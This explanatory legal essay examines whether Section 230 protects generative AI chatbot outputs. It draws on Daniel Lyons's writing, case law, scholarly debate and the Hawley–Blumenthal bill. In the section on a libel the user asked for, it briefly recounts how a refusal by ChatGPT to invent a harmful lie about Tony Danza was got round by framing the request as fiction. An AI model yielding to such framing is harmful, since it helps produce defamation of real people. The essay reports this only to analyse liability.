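# Daniel Lyons on whether Section 230 protects the outputs of generative AI chatbots

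## What Section 230 protects and how the question about chatbots arose

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields online services from most lawsuits over material that somebody else supplied. The victim of a libellous Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but, in general, not Facebook. The law is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content in response to a user's prompt. When a chatbot such as ChatGPT produces a false and damaging statement about a real person, there may be no outside author, so the injured person will naturally try to hold the company that runs the chatbot responsible. Whether that company can claim the immunity was still "hotly debated" in January 2026, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026).

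Daniel Lyons (not the technology journalist Dan Lyons) is a Boston College law professor who specialises in telecommunications and internet law. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, credits him with over 250 AEI blog posts on technology policy, including generative AI. On that blog, AEIdeas, Lyons has asked whether a system like ChatGPT falls outside Section 230 because it is itself an "information content provider". Most of the dispute concerns this term, which comes from the statute.

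### Why Congress passed the law

Under American libel law, a newspaper is liable for what it prints, even when an outsider wrote it, but a bookshop is generally not liable for a book whose contents it did not know. In the early 1990s, judges had to decide which of the two an online service resembled. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York ruled that CompuServe was not liable because it had no chance to review the publication at issue before it went onto its computers. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Prodigy had deleted some posts on its message boards as offensive or in bad taste. A New York state court held that this made it a publisher, responsible for a libellous message it had failed to delete from a financial board.

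In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that under *Stratton Oakmont* a service that filtered some messages became liable for all of them, while a service that never looked at its boards escaped liability. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and told the court in that case that, if it had to choose, it would stop deleting anything. Congress passed Section 230 the year after *Stratton Oakmont*, and the legislators' report on the bill named the decision as one they meant to overrule.

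Protecting children was a large part of the motive for Section 230. Gilchrist (2025), in *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States*, notes that the provision began as a measure to shield children from inappropriate content, and its heading in the U.S. Code is still *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. But Congress also wrote a broader aim into the policy clause, a free market in internet services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The two aims are compatible when a website is deciding which posts to take down, but they diverge in lawsuits that don't involve taking down posts, which include most complaints about chatbots.

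### How the definitions fit together

Section 230's central immunity is in subsection (c)(1), which bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". In *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc*, Judge M. Margaret McKeown (2016) breaks this into three conditions, all of which must hold. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the plaintiff must be trying to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker, and the information must have come from another information content provider.

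Subsection (f) defines these terms. An interactive computer service, under (f)(2), is any information service, system or access software provider that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Courts read this broadly enough to include ordinary websites. An access software provider, under (f)(4), makes software or tools that do at least one of several things: "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content", "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or handle content in other listed ways, which include caching, searching, reorganising and translating it. An information content provider, under (f)(3), is anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

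Under these definitions, immunity depends more on the activity than on the company. When readers comment on an article on a newspaper's website, the newspaper is running an interactive computer service and is immune for those comments. It is not immune for the article, which its own staff wrote, because the newspaper is itself the information content provider and the content did not come from "another" one. Kozinski made the general point that one website can be immune for some of what it displays and open to suit for the rest.

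Because of the words "in part", two parties can both be responsible for the same information, so a company is not protected just because a user helped create it. But (f)(4) favors companies. Congress seems to have expected a protected service to select and digest other people's material, and if so, doing that cannot by itself make the service a content provider. Congress did not define "creation" or "development", so it left judges to decide when digesting becomes creating.

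Subsection (e) exempts federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and certain sex-trafficking claims from the immunity, regardless of who wrote the content. State law that conflicts with Section 230 is not exempt, which matters here because libel is mostly a matter of state law. If a company loses the immunity, the plaintiff still has to prove the underlying claim, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress.

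### The material contribution test

The leading attempt to define "development" came from a lawsuit against Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had a room with people who wanted one. Before users could search or post, the site required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to say what they wanted in a housemate on the same points. It listed the permitted answers in drop-down menus, displayed users' choices on their profile pages and used those choices to filter searches and email alerts. For example, a user who identified as a gay man got no alert about a room whose owner had ruled out gay men. Two fair housing councils sued the site for discrimination, and it invoked Section 230, arguing that its users had supplied the answers.

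Kozinski wrote that "develop", in its broadest sense, could cover almost anything a website does, including ordinary search, which would eliminate the immunity. In the narrow sense the dissenting judges preferred, he said, the word added nothing to "create". He chose a meaning between the two, under which a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", but not if it merely improves or arranges the content.

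The court denied Roommates.com immunity for its profile pages and filters because the site had written the questions, supplied the answers and turned away anyone who would not choose, and the alleged discrimination lay in those acts. The site kept its immunity for an open text box, "Additional Comments", where some users typed plainly racial preferences, because it had given them no guidance on what to write and published their comments unchanged. Kozinski also wanted courts to decide close cases in the website's favor, because immunity is worth little if a company can establish it only after years of litigation.

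In one of his examples, an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message stays immune, but an editor who removes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork" is not immune, because that edit makes an innocent message libellous.

Section 230 protected Yelp in *Kimzey v. Yelp*. Douglas Kimzey, a locksmith near Seattle, had a one-star review on Yelp from a customer who complained that a $50 quote had turned into a demand for $35 plus $175. Kimzey argued, among other things, that the star rating was Yelp's own content because Yelp had designed the star and chosen its colour. McKeown rejected this argument because the stars summarised what users had entered and did "absolutely nothing to enhance the defamatory sting of the message". Eight years earlier, she had written the dissent in *Roommates.com*, accusing the majority of upending settled law. In *Kimzey*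 she applied the majority's test and reported that other federal appeals courts had generally adopted it, which suggests that the test had become firmly established.

In both cases a human user had typed or chosen something, and the judges had to divide responsibility between that user and the website. The test works well for that purpose. A court does not need it when a company creates the unlawful content outright, because creating the content is enough to forfeit the immunity. So a judge in a chatbot case must first decide whether anyone other than the company supplied the offending words.

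### *Gonzalez v. Google* and Justice Gorsuch's remark

Kozinski had said that a website may offer users "neutral tools" without becoming a developer of what users do with those tools. Some appeals courts later applied the phrase to recommendation algorithms. They held that a company kept its immunity if its algorithm handled harmful and harmless posts by the same objective criteria. One such case reached the Supreme Court, which had never interpreted Section 230.

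ISIS attackers killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American college student, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, for aiding and abetting terrorism. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, they alleged that Google's algorithms recommended ISIS videos and so helped the group spread its message. A district court dismissed the claim under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The question before the Supreme Court, according to the Federalist Society, was whether Section 230(c)(1) protects a service that makes "targeted recommendations" of other people's content.

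The justices heard argument on February 21, 2023. Clarence Thomas observed that the algorithm that brought ISIS videos to people interested in ISIS also brought cooking videos to people interested in cooking. Eric Schnapper, for the family, replied that neutrality is not part of the statutory defence. Lisa Blatt, for Google, argued that all publishing involves organising material, so allowing claims about organisation would let plaintiffs plead around (c)(1) every time. Elena Kagan called Section 230 a "pre-algorithm statute" but wondered whether changing its reach was a job for Congress, since the justices were hardly "the nine greatest experts on the internet". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court sounds wary of weakening Section 230* (2023), the family's side faced mostly sceptical questions. Lyons's law school, Boston College, has a page on his work on the case that lists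 an AEI post with a similar title, "Supreme Court Seems Skeptical in YouTube Algorithm Case".

Neil Gorsuch brought up artificial intelligence while questioning Schnapper, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). He started from (f)(4) and its language about picking, choosing, analysing and digesting. He asked Schnapper to assume that a search engine that does these things is an access software provider and normally protected, and that a company becomes a content provider under (f)(3) only by doing something more. He then restated what he took to be the family's objection to the "neutral tools" rule, that AI can generate its own content even while it follows neutral rules. He said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which would be content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting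 content. And that is not protected."

"Let's assume that's right," he went on, and asked what to do about YouTube's recommendations. He said the Court could find that YouTube generates its own content when it tells a viewer what is "up next", or that this is closer to picking and choosing. It could also send the case back for the Ninth Circuit to consider whether a neutral algorithm sometimes generates content through AI. He asked what was wrong with that last option. "It's not our theory," Schnapper said, but he preferred it to Google's. When pressed on whether the analysis was correct, Schnapper agreed that software could create something new. He gave the example of a catalogue of ISIS videos, which he compared to a compilation under copyright law.

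The line about poetry is a premise that one justice adopted for a question about video recommendations. It is not a ruling and binds no court. It also rests on a reading of (f)(4) that Schnapper contested. Brett Kavanaugh suggested to him that, under the family's theory, a website would lose the immunity because of the same activities that make it an interactive computer service. Schnapper answered that the list in (f)(4) describes only makers of access software, such as the companies that handed out diskettes in 1996 so that customers could get online, and does not apply to a site like YouTube. If he is right, a chatbot company would have to show that it is that kind of software provider before it could rely on the word "digest".

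Still, Gorsuch's remark shows how naturally the statute's wording leads to the question about chatbots, and commentators took it up at once. In his exchange with Schnapper, Gorsuch named no product and asked nothing about chatbots, but Lawfare, a website on law and national security, introduced a podcast by saying he had asked whether Section 230 applies to a model like ChatGPT. The day after the argument, the technology policy scholar Matt Perault (2023) published *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, and former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, soon told the *Washington Post* much the same.

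The Court disposed of the case on May 18, 2023 without ruling on Section 230. Inside Class Actions' *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) describes an unsigned, three-page opinion that relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case decided the same day. The Gonzalez lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those against Twitter. Since the allegations against Twitter did not state a claim under the anti-terrorism law, most of the Gonzalez complaint would fail too, whatever Section 230 meant. The justices wrote that they "decline to address the application of Section 230", as quoted by the Free Speech Center at MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University). They vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment, and in July the Ninth Circuit returned the case to the district court (*Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, 2023).

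*Roommates.com* and *Kimzey* still stood, and lower courts continued to apply the material contribution test. In June, two senators introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity outright. When the Congressional Research Service surveyed the subject that December, no court had decided whether Section 230 covers the output of generative AI products.

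## Is a chatbot an information content provider? Lyons's reading and its rivals

Searches did not find Lyons's AEIdeas post on Section 230, so any account of his answer would be a guess. In March 2026 he published two articles with AEI on a related question, whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce, but neither mentions Section 230. The first is still useful because it lists the people who might count as the author of a chatbot's words, and the rival readings of Section 230 disagree mainly about which of those people matter.

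Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, lists three possible speakers: the user, who writes the prompt and steers the conversation; the developer, whose choices of training material, design and guardrails affect the output; and "the platform as publisher of the output". The speaker could also be some combination of these. He thinks the list hardly matters to his own argument. He calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest", since courts have never required a human author to protect speech.

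Under Section 230, a court must determine who supplied the information, because the immunity depends on it. Even partial responsibility is enough to lose that immunity, so Lyons's "some combination" would hurt a chatbot company's defense if a judge applied it to the statute. But Lyons does not apply it that way, and affecting an output is a looser connection than being responsible for creating or developing it.

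### The case against immunity

Perault's article of February 22, 2023 set out the case against immunity early. He expected generative AI to open "a new era in the platform liability wars", because Section 230 had shielded earlier websites, chat rooms and video apps from liability for what their users posted but would not shield ChatGPT. His main argument, as a critic summarised it, is that ChatGPT is a co-creator of its outputs, or, in the language of the courts, a material contributor. This fairly modest claim suits the statute, because Perault has to show only that the company contributed materially to the output, not that the user contributed nothing.

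Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who co-wrote Section 230, say more firmly that it does not protect AI chatbots. Cox said so in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* on May 19, 2023, the day after the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez*. That September, Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content".

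Judges have to interpret the text that Congress passed in 1996, and what two of its drafters think in 2023 does not bind them. The claim that ChatGPT creates content "by definition" is also somewhat hasty. ChatGPT does create content in the everyday sense, since it produces new paragraphs, but the narrower statutory question is whether the company is responsible for the particular information that injured the plaintiff. A chatbot that quotes an accusation from a blog post has not created that accusation, even though it has created the answer containing it.

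Eugene Volokh, a law professor who works on free speech, deals with this difficulty better. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that he would be immune if he reposted defamatory text that was already online, but not if he wrote a new defamatory post, even if he copied each word from a different web page. "Likewise for AI programs," he concludes. This example meets the objection that a language model only recombines what other people have written, because the defamatory meaning comes from assembling the words and is not in any of the source pages.

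Volokh also thinks this is a sensible place to draw the line. If Alan defames Betty on a WordPress blog and the post turns up in Google's results, readers can see that Alan wrote it and can discount it if he is a crank. When a chatbot composes the sentence, readers have no such author to judge. In his August 2023 article "Liability for AI Output", Volokh concluded that AI companies are liable for defamatory output under certain conditions. The Columbia Journalism Review, reporting on the article, said there was a consensus that Section 230 does not apply to AI. That was the majority view, but two University of Arizona scholars and at least one prominent internet lawyer had already argued otherwise that year.

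John Bergmayer opposes Section 230 protection for chatbots, even though he works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that generally defends the law. In *Sorry Sydney* (Sydney was an internal name for Microsoft's Bing chatbot), he calls Section 230 a good law that enables services that could not exist without it, but he says no one has made the case for extending it to large language models. He argues that the companies that deploy these models don't publish or republish other people's content, but generate new content with neural networks trained on it. He therefore thinks the ordinary rule should apply, that companies have a duty of care and are responsible for the harm they cause. His argument depends on how much the output transforms its sources, which varies a good deal from one answer to the next.

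Former congressman Brad Carson gave the same reading in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026, the day Lyons's first article appeared. He said that an AI company is responsible "in significant measure" for what its model produces, so the immunity does not apply under the statute's literal text. But he also asked Congress to clarify the point quickly, before lower courts extended the immunity further than the text allows. He had in mind *Zeran*, a 1997 appeals court decision that read Section 230 broadly and that later courts followed.

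### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, an internet lawyer, published the best-known reply to Perault, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, in Techdirt on March 17, 2023. She accepts the material contribution test and argues that ChatGPT is protected under it. In her view, a website must do "something more than just augmenting, curating, and displaying content" before it becomes the content's creator, whether a person or an algorithm does the curating. She quotes *Kimzey v. Yelp*, which distinguishes the acts needed to display unwelcome content from responsibility for what makes that content illegal.

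Miers then compares ChatGPT to Google Search. Both depend on third-party input, since they produce nothing until a user types something and they draw on text that other people wrote. Under each link, a search engine shows a snippet that its software has selected from the page and shortened. Nobody thinks of Google as the author of those lines. If a search engine is doing ordinary publishing when it selects and condenses web text, Miers sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently. In Reason that June, Bailey (2023) repeated her comparison while attacking the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which he thought would kill the new products early in their development.

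Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023), two Arizona scholars, reached a similar conclusion in a law journal, arguing that Section 230 "is likely to protect" the creators of such services.

Miers's argument relies on the user's prompt and the source text, and the part about the prompt is weaker. If a user types "Who is this person?" and the chatbot replies that the person is a thief, the user prompted the answer but did not supply the accusation. *Roommates.com* is a problem for Miers here too, because the site lost its immunity for profile pages that its users had filled in, since user input does not protect a company if the unlawful part came from the company.

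The comparison with snippets is more persuasive, but it depends on how the chatbot produced its answer. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights to reduce its errors. When a user asks a question, the model uses those weights to produce a reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. It sometimes reproduces a passage from its training text, but usually its sentences don't come from any particular page. Many chatbots can also search the web and give the model the pages they find before it replies. A chatbot is close to a search engine when it quotes those pages, but not when it answers from its weights alone.

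Even a chatbot that searches the web can produce a claim that no page contains. In a case that Glyn Moody described on Techdirt in July 2026, two Munich publishers complained about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. For certain searches, the summaries had tied the publishers to scams and subscription traps. The Regional Court of Munich found that the software had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. It granted a temporary injunction and treated the overview, unlike a list of search results, as Google's own content. The court was applying German law, so its ruling is no guide to how an American judge should read Section 230. But the facts are a problem for the snippet comparison in any jurisdiction, because a linked page may not support the sentence beside the link.

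### Readings that depend on the product

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue against categorical immunity for AI in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024). They considered three types of legal claim over harmful outputs of the kind that testers provoke on purpose: defamation, speech integral to a crime, and wrongful death. For each, they found that the immunity analysis depends on technical details of algorithm design, so it may be a mistake to ask whether chatbots in general have immunity. They also see many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates, so a plaintiff who defeats the Section 230 defence may still lose.

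They also ask judges and legislators to consider which designs the law will reward. If courts protected quotations but not paraphrases, companies would have a reason to build chatbots that quote. That might improve accuracy, but it would make the products less useful for anyone who wants a long document explained. Guardrails are a harder problem, because a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests or soften certain answers is shaping its output, and a plaintiff could cite that as evidence that the company helped develop the content. A company that feared this argument might do less of this training, just as *Stratton Oakmont* discouraged message boards from deleting offensive posts.

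Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in Reason in January 2026, also thought the answer would vary with the application, the user's input and the guardrails. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* lists similar factors: how the user wrote the prompt and with what intention, what was in the data, and how the algorithm interpreted the request. It then suggests that the problem depends on how neutral the model is. Neutrality seems the wrong thing to measure, because a model could invent crimes for everybody at the same rate and still be neutral. Gorsuch had raised much the same difficulty in the *Gonzalez* oral argument.

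Law firms have begun to use the distinction in advising clients. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* says that Section 230 may protect companies when they use generative AI to moderate users' content, but may not when the AI enhances or revises it. The firm recommends keeping hosting separate from generating content. Its advice shows that lawyers already expect one company to be immune for some of its AI features and exposed to liability for others, though the advice is cautious and does not predict how any particular case will end.

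Opinion has shifted a little since 2023, mostly towards doubt. Brown reports that Miers now thinks generative AI will need a new immunity tailored to it, which suggests less than full confidence that the old one applies. On the other side, Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, apparently a later piece than Bergmayer's, says "the jury is still out" on whether Section 230 covers chatbot outputs. Fortune (2025) quoted a commentator who said that the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", but who conceded that no court had definitively settled the question.

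### Four ways to defame Jane Roe

An invented case makes it easier to see where these readings disagree. Jane Roe is an accountant who has never defrauded anyone. A chatbot produces text saying that she committed fraud, and she sues the company behind it for libel. Assume that the company runs an interactive computer service and that Roe's claim treats it as a publisher, so that the only remaining issue is whether the information came from somebody else. The chatbot might have produced the claim in any of four ways:

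- It quoted a sentence from a web page.
- It rewrote a draft that the user had supplied.
- It invented the claim.
- It summarised a false news article.

Lyons's articles do not settle any of the four situations under Section 230. He comes closest in the second article, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), where he says the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim when a chatbot generates demonstrably false and harmful statements about a real person. He adds in parentheses that other legal questions may arise, such as who the speaker is and whether that person is at fault. Roe could rely on his First Amendment point in all four situations, but she would still have to deal with Section 230.

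In the quotation case, a user asks what people have written about Roe, and the chatbot searches the web and reproduces a blogger's sentence, "Jane Roe defrauded her clients," in quotation marks and with a link. The company is probably immune, because the blogger wrote the libellous accusation and the company's software only chose and displayed it. Volokh would be immune if he reposted the same sentence on his blog, and Miers's snippet comparison fits almost exactly. Bergmayer's main reason for denying immunity, that models generate new content, barely applies to a sentence copied word for word. Immunity would not cover anything the model added around the quotation, such as an opening remark that Roe is a well-known crook. It also would not cover a made-up quotation, since the model would have generated the accusation and falsely attributed it to the blogger.

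In the rewrite example, the accusation comes from the user. A disgruntled client pastes in a draft complaint saying that Roe cheated him out of his savings and asks for something more formal. The chatbot returns, "Ms Roe defrauded me of my savings." The chatbot resembles Kozinski's editor, who corrects the spelling in a message and stays immune. The rewritten complaint also goes back to the person who made the accusation, so most of the damage to Roe begins when he posts it. James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes new conditions for when a model counts as a content provider. It would treat the user as the originating speaker in some cases, even where the model should ideally have refused the prompt.

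The company might still be a "co-creator," in Perault's term, because the model produced the new wording, and Crowell & Moring would warn companies that revising users' text is risky. But under the material contribution test, new wording matters only if it makes the text unlawful. The company would risk losing Section 230 protection if the client had written only that Roe was careless with money and the chatbot had changed this to an accusation of embezzlement, or if the chatbot had added a criminal conviction to make the letter more convincing.

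The invention is the hardest of the four for the company to defend. A user asks who Jane Roe is, and the model, with no source for it, replies that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. The user supplied only a name and a question. The people who wrote the training text supplied the language in general, and perhaps true reports about other people's frauds, but none of them accused Roe, so it is hard to see who "another information content provider" could be. Perault, Wyden and Cox, Volokh and Bergmayer would all deny immunity. Miers can say that the model did nothing until the user prompted it, but her own quotation from *Kimzey* counts against her, because nobody outside the company is responsible for what makes this answer actionable. She would do better to argue that the company did not choose the accusation and that its software applied the same process to Roe as to everyone else. That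 is a reasonable argument about fault, which Roe must still prove if the immunity fails, but it does not make the accusation someone else's information.

The readings diverge most over summaries. Suppose a local news site has published a false article saying that Roe billed clients for work she never did. The chatbot finds the article and tells the user, in its own words, that Roe committed fraud. Under the material contribution test, the company has a respectable argument for immunity, since the news site made the accusation and the chatbot only shortened it. Miers would call the summary a longer snippet. McKeown similarly treated Yelp's stars as a condensed form of what users had entered, and the statute lists digesting content among the things a protected software provider may do.

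Bergmayer would answer that the company's model composed a new sentence. A human columnist who retold the article in fresh words would be responsible for the column, and it isn't obvious why software should be treated better. Volokh's distinction between reposting a text and writing a new one supports this view, but his example doesn't quite fit this case. In his example, the writer assembles scattered words into an accusation that no source had made, whereas here the news site had made the accusation in full. The disagreement is over whether "creation" means composing the sentence or originating the accusation, and the statute's wording is compatible with both.

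Accuracy matters as well. If the article said that the police investigated Roe and cleared her, and the chatbot reported only that she committed fraud, then the model has done what Kozinski's other editor did by deleting the word "not", and the company should lose under the material contribution test. To determine whether a summary was accurate, a court would need to know whether the model had access to the article when it wrote the summary, and would then have to compare the two texts. Gathering that evidence takes time and money, so a company might be entitled to immunity for a faithful summary and still spend years in litigation establishing it, as Kozinski had feared for websites.

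## The Hawley–Blumenthal proposal and Lyons's response

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would deny Section 230 immunity to the chatbot company in all four of Jane Roe's cases, including the one in which the chatbot only quoted a blogger.

### What the bill would change

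The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would add two provisions to Section 230. The first would go in subsection (e), which lists the laws that the immunity does not affect. With one exception, nothing in Section 230 would limit a civil claim or criminal charge against the provider of an interactive computer service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service.

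The exception is (c)(2)(A), which protects a service that blocks or removes objectionable material in good faith. The bill would remove the main immunity in (c)(1) and a smaller one in (c)(2)(B) for companies that supply filtering tools to others. The immunity already excludes federal criminal law, so in criminal cases the bill matters mainly for state prosecutions. It creates no new offence or right to sue, so Roe would still have to prove libel. It also applies only to providers, whereas (c)(1) protects a "provider or user", so someone who pastes a chatbot's false answer into a forum could still argue that the information came from someone else.

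The second addition defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The law firm Proskauer called this definition very broad. It depends on what the system can do, so a chatbot would meet it even when it copied a sentence word for word. The "and" looks careless because, read literally, it could exclude a chatbot that produces only text, but a court would probably not read it that way.

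Under the bill, people could sue a service over harmful AI-made material only if the service itself had used or provided the AI. Insurance Journal (2023) was therefore only partly right when it reported that the bill would let people sue social media companies for spreading such material, including deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Suppose a stranger makes a fake video of Roe with one company's software and posts it on another company's site. The software company would have no immunity, but the site would keep its immunity for hosting the video unless its own generative AI had played some part.

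### The sponsors' case

Deepfakes were the sponsors' main example. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), Senator Josh Hawley's office warned that people could now suffer "life-destroying consequences" for things they never said or did. Hawley wanted victims to have "their day in court" and did not want Congress to repeat with AI what he saw as its mistake with Big Tech. Blumenthal said AI companies should take responsibility for their business decisions while they are developing products. A month earlier, the two had held a hearing where all three witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that Congress needed to act.

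The argument about a day in court is strongest when a chatbot invents an accusation, because the victim has no outside author to sue. Volokh wrote in a 2023 paper, which Reason quoted in 2026, that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The argument is weaker in Roe's quotation and rewrite cases, where she could sue the blogger or the disgruntled client.

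Blumenthal called the bill a "first step" towards wider rules. According to R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, the framework that he and Hawley proposed that summer also included a new AI agency, licences for high-powered systems and transparency requirements. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposed the whole package. But S. 1993 doesn't include the agency or the licences, so someone who dislikes both could still support it.

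### What Lyons has argued about similar laws

Two pieces by Lyons bear on the bill. Neither mentions it, so applying them to S. 1993 is a matter of inference.

The older piece is his testimony to a House subcommittee on December 1, 2021, eighteen months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. The subcommittee was considering proposals to remove Section 230 protection from services that use algorithms to choose what each user sees. In *Assessing Proposed Reforms to the Twenty-Six Words that Created the Internet*, Lyons (2021) warned the members that "we tinker with this regime at our peril." He repeatedly raised concerns about whether the terms were precise, how companies would behave to avoid lawsuits, and whether small firms could afford the result.

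Lyons cited two earlier laws as evidence. In 2018 Congress enacted FOSTA, which removed Section 230 immunity for certain claims about prostitution and sex trafficking. He pointed to a study in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review* that concluded FOSTA had chilled speech, made sex work more dangerous and made it harder for police to find trafficked people. He used a 1991 law against automatic telephone diallers as an example of vague drafting. Lawyers stretched its definition to cover calls that help people log in securely, and the number of cases rose from 351 in 2010 to 4,638 in 2016. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021.

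One of the 2021 bills, HR 5596, would have removed immunity when a personalised recommendation "materially contributes" to physical or severe emotional injury. Lyons thought these terms too vague and expected platforms to cut back useful sorting to avoid liability. S. 1993 looks worse by that standard, because it requires no particular injury and the conduct only has to "involve" the AI, without any material contribution from it. Lyons would probably object to its drafting too.

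It is harder to infer that Lyons would object to the result. In 2021 he defended Section 230 because it spares companies the cost of policing what other people post, and algorithms because they help users find what they want in that material. Neither reason obviously applies when a chatbot invents an accusation.

In the later piece, an AEIdeas post of September 18, 2025 titled *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) criticised a Colorado law that places special duties on organisations using AI in "high risk" decisions such as hiring and lending, and a New York City law that requires annual bias audits of AI hiring tools. This time he objected to the idea of separate liability rules for AI. He argued that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor or a badly designed algorithm. He preferred Utah's approach, under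 which using AI is no defence to a consumer protection claim. In his view, defendants should not be able to blame the AI, but they also should not "face unique litigation risk merely for using AI".

How this principle applies to S. 1993 depends on whether Section 230 already protects chatbot companies. If it does, the bill would remove that protection because of the technology they use, which is the kind of special treatment Lyons opposes. If it doesn't, as Cox and Wyden believe, then denying immunity for invented accusations only confirms that a chatbot company is in the same position as a newspaper, and Lyons should have little objection. Quotations are different on either view, because a search engine that displayed the blogger's sentence about Roe would normally be immune, while under the bill a chatbot that displayed the same sentence would not be. Lyons's principle therefore counts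 against the bill as Hawley and Blumenthal wrote it, but not clearly against a narrower bill that covers only what a model originates.

### Services with an AI feature

Proskauer noted that the sponsors promised in their press release to strip immunity from "AI companies", but that the bill's text applies to any interactive computer service. The bill might therefore reach ordinary services with generative AI built in, which the firm suspected the drafters had not intended.

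*Even If You Hate Both AI And Section 230*, a Techdirt article that R Street excerpted on its website, put the objection more strongly, claiming that the bill in effect "strips 230 from any company that offers AI in its products". That overstates the bill's reach. If a restaurant review site has an AI assistant for booking tables and a customer writes a libellous review, the assistant has nothing to do with the conduct underlying the claim, so the site should keep its immunity for the review. The article also predicted, more plausibly, that plaintiffs would allege some generative AI component to avoid an early dismissal and drag out the case.

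Content moderation would give plaintiffs a good opportunity to use the bill. Suppose a review site uses a language model to screen reviews and the model lets a libellous one through. S. 1993 preserves the clause that protects the site when it takes a review down, but the site's protection for leaving a review up comes from (c)(1), which the bill would remove if the conduct "involves" generative AI. The site could reply that the claim concerns the customer's words and not its screening software, and it might well win. But a cautious lawyer would still see a reason to stop screening with AI. Congress passed Section 230 after *Stratton Oakmont* to remove much the same incentive.

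The sponsors could address most of this objection by limiting the bill to claims over content that the service's own AI generated. Their stated aim is to hold AI companies responsible for harmful AI content, which does not require a broader bill.

### A libel that the user asked for

In its analysis of the bill, R Street Institute raised a different objection, about users who deliberately produce harmful content. In its example, ChatGPT refused to "create a harmful lie" about the actor Tony Danza. But when told to assume that Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason, it supplied a "unique and peculiar allergy" and added that this was entirely a work of fiction. A user could remove the disclaimers and publish the rest as fact. R Street argued that S. 1993 would then make OpenAI liable "for content the user forced it to assemble", and that AI companies "could not operate at all" under such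 a rule, because people will always find ways around the safeguards.

This conflates losing an immunity with losing a lawsuit. Danza would still have to prove defamation. ChatGPT labelled the story as fiction and gave it to a person who had asked for fiction, so it is hard to see how that reply damaged his reputation. The damage would come from the user who removed the label. OpenAI has other defences and would probably win even without Section 230.

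Winning might take longer, though, which is the better version of R Street's point. Immunity can end a case before the expensive stages, whereas arguments about fault and reputation often cannot. The bill would also remove a respectable immunity argument in cases like Roe's rewrite, where the user supplied the accusation and the chatbot only made it more formal. The sponsors reply that victims deserve a day in court, but that does not explain why they should be able to sue the chatbot company when the person who made the accusation is known.

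R Street's economic warnings are less useful. R Street credited Section 230 with much of the growth of the US digital economy, which had a gross output of $3.7 trillion in 2021, and warned that the bill would help China catch up. But companies built that economy largely before generative AI existed, and the figure doesn't show how much losing the immunity would harm chatbots.

### Whether Congress needs to act

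The bill may seem unnecessary if the statute already excludes chatbots. Its sponsors were inconsistent on that point. In their press release, they said the bill would "clarify" that the immunity does not apply, and Axios' *First look* (2023) described it the same way, but the bill's official title begins "To waive immunity", which suggests that there is an immunity to waive. The title would be poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, since two senators wrote the bill in 2023, but a company's lawyer might still cite it as a sign that Congress thought chatbots were protected.

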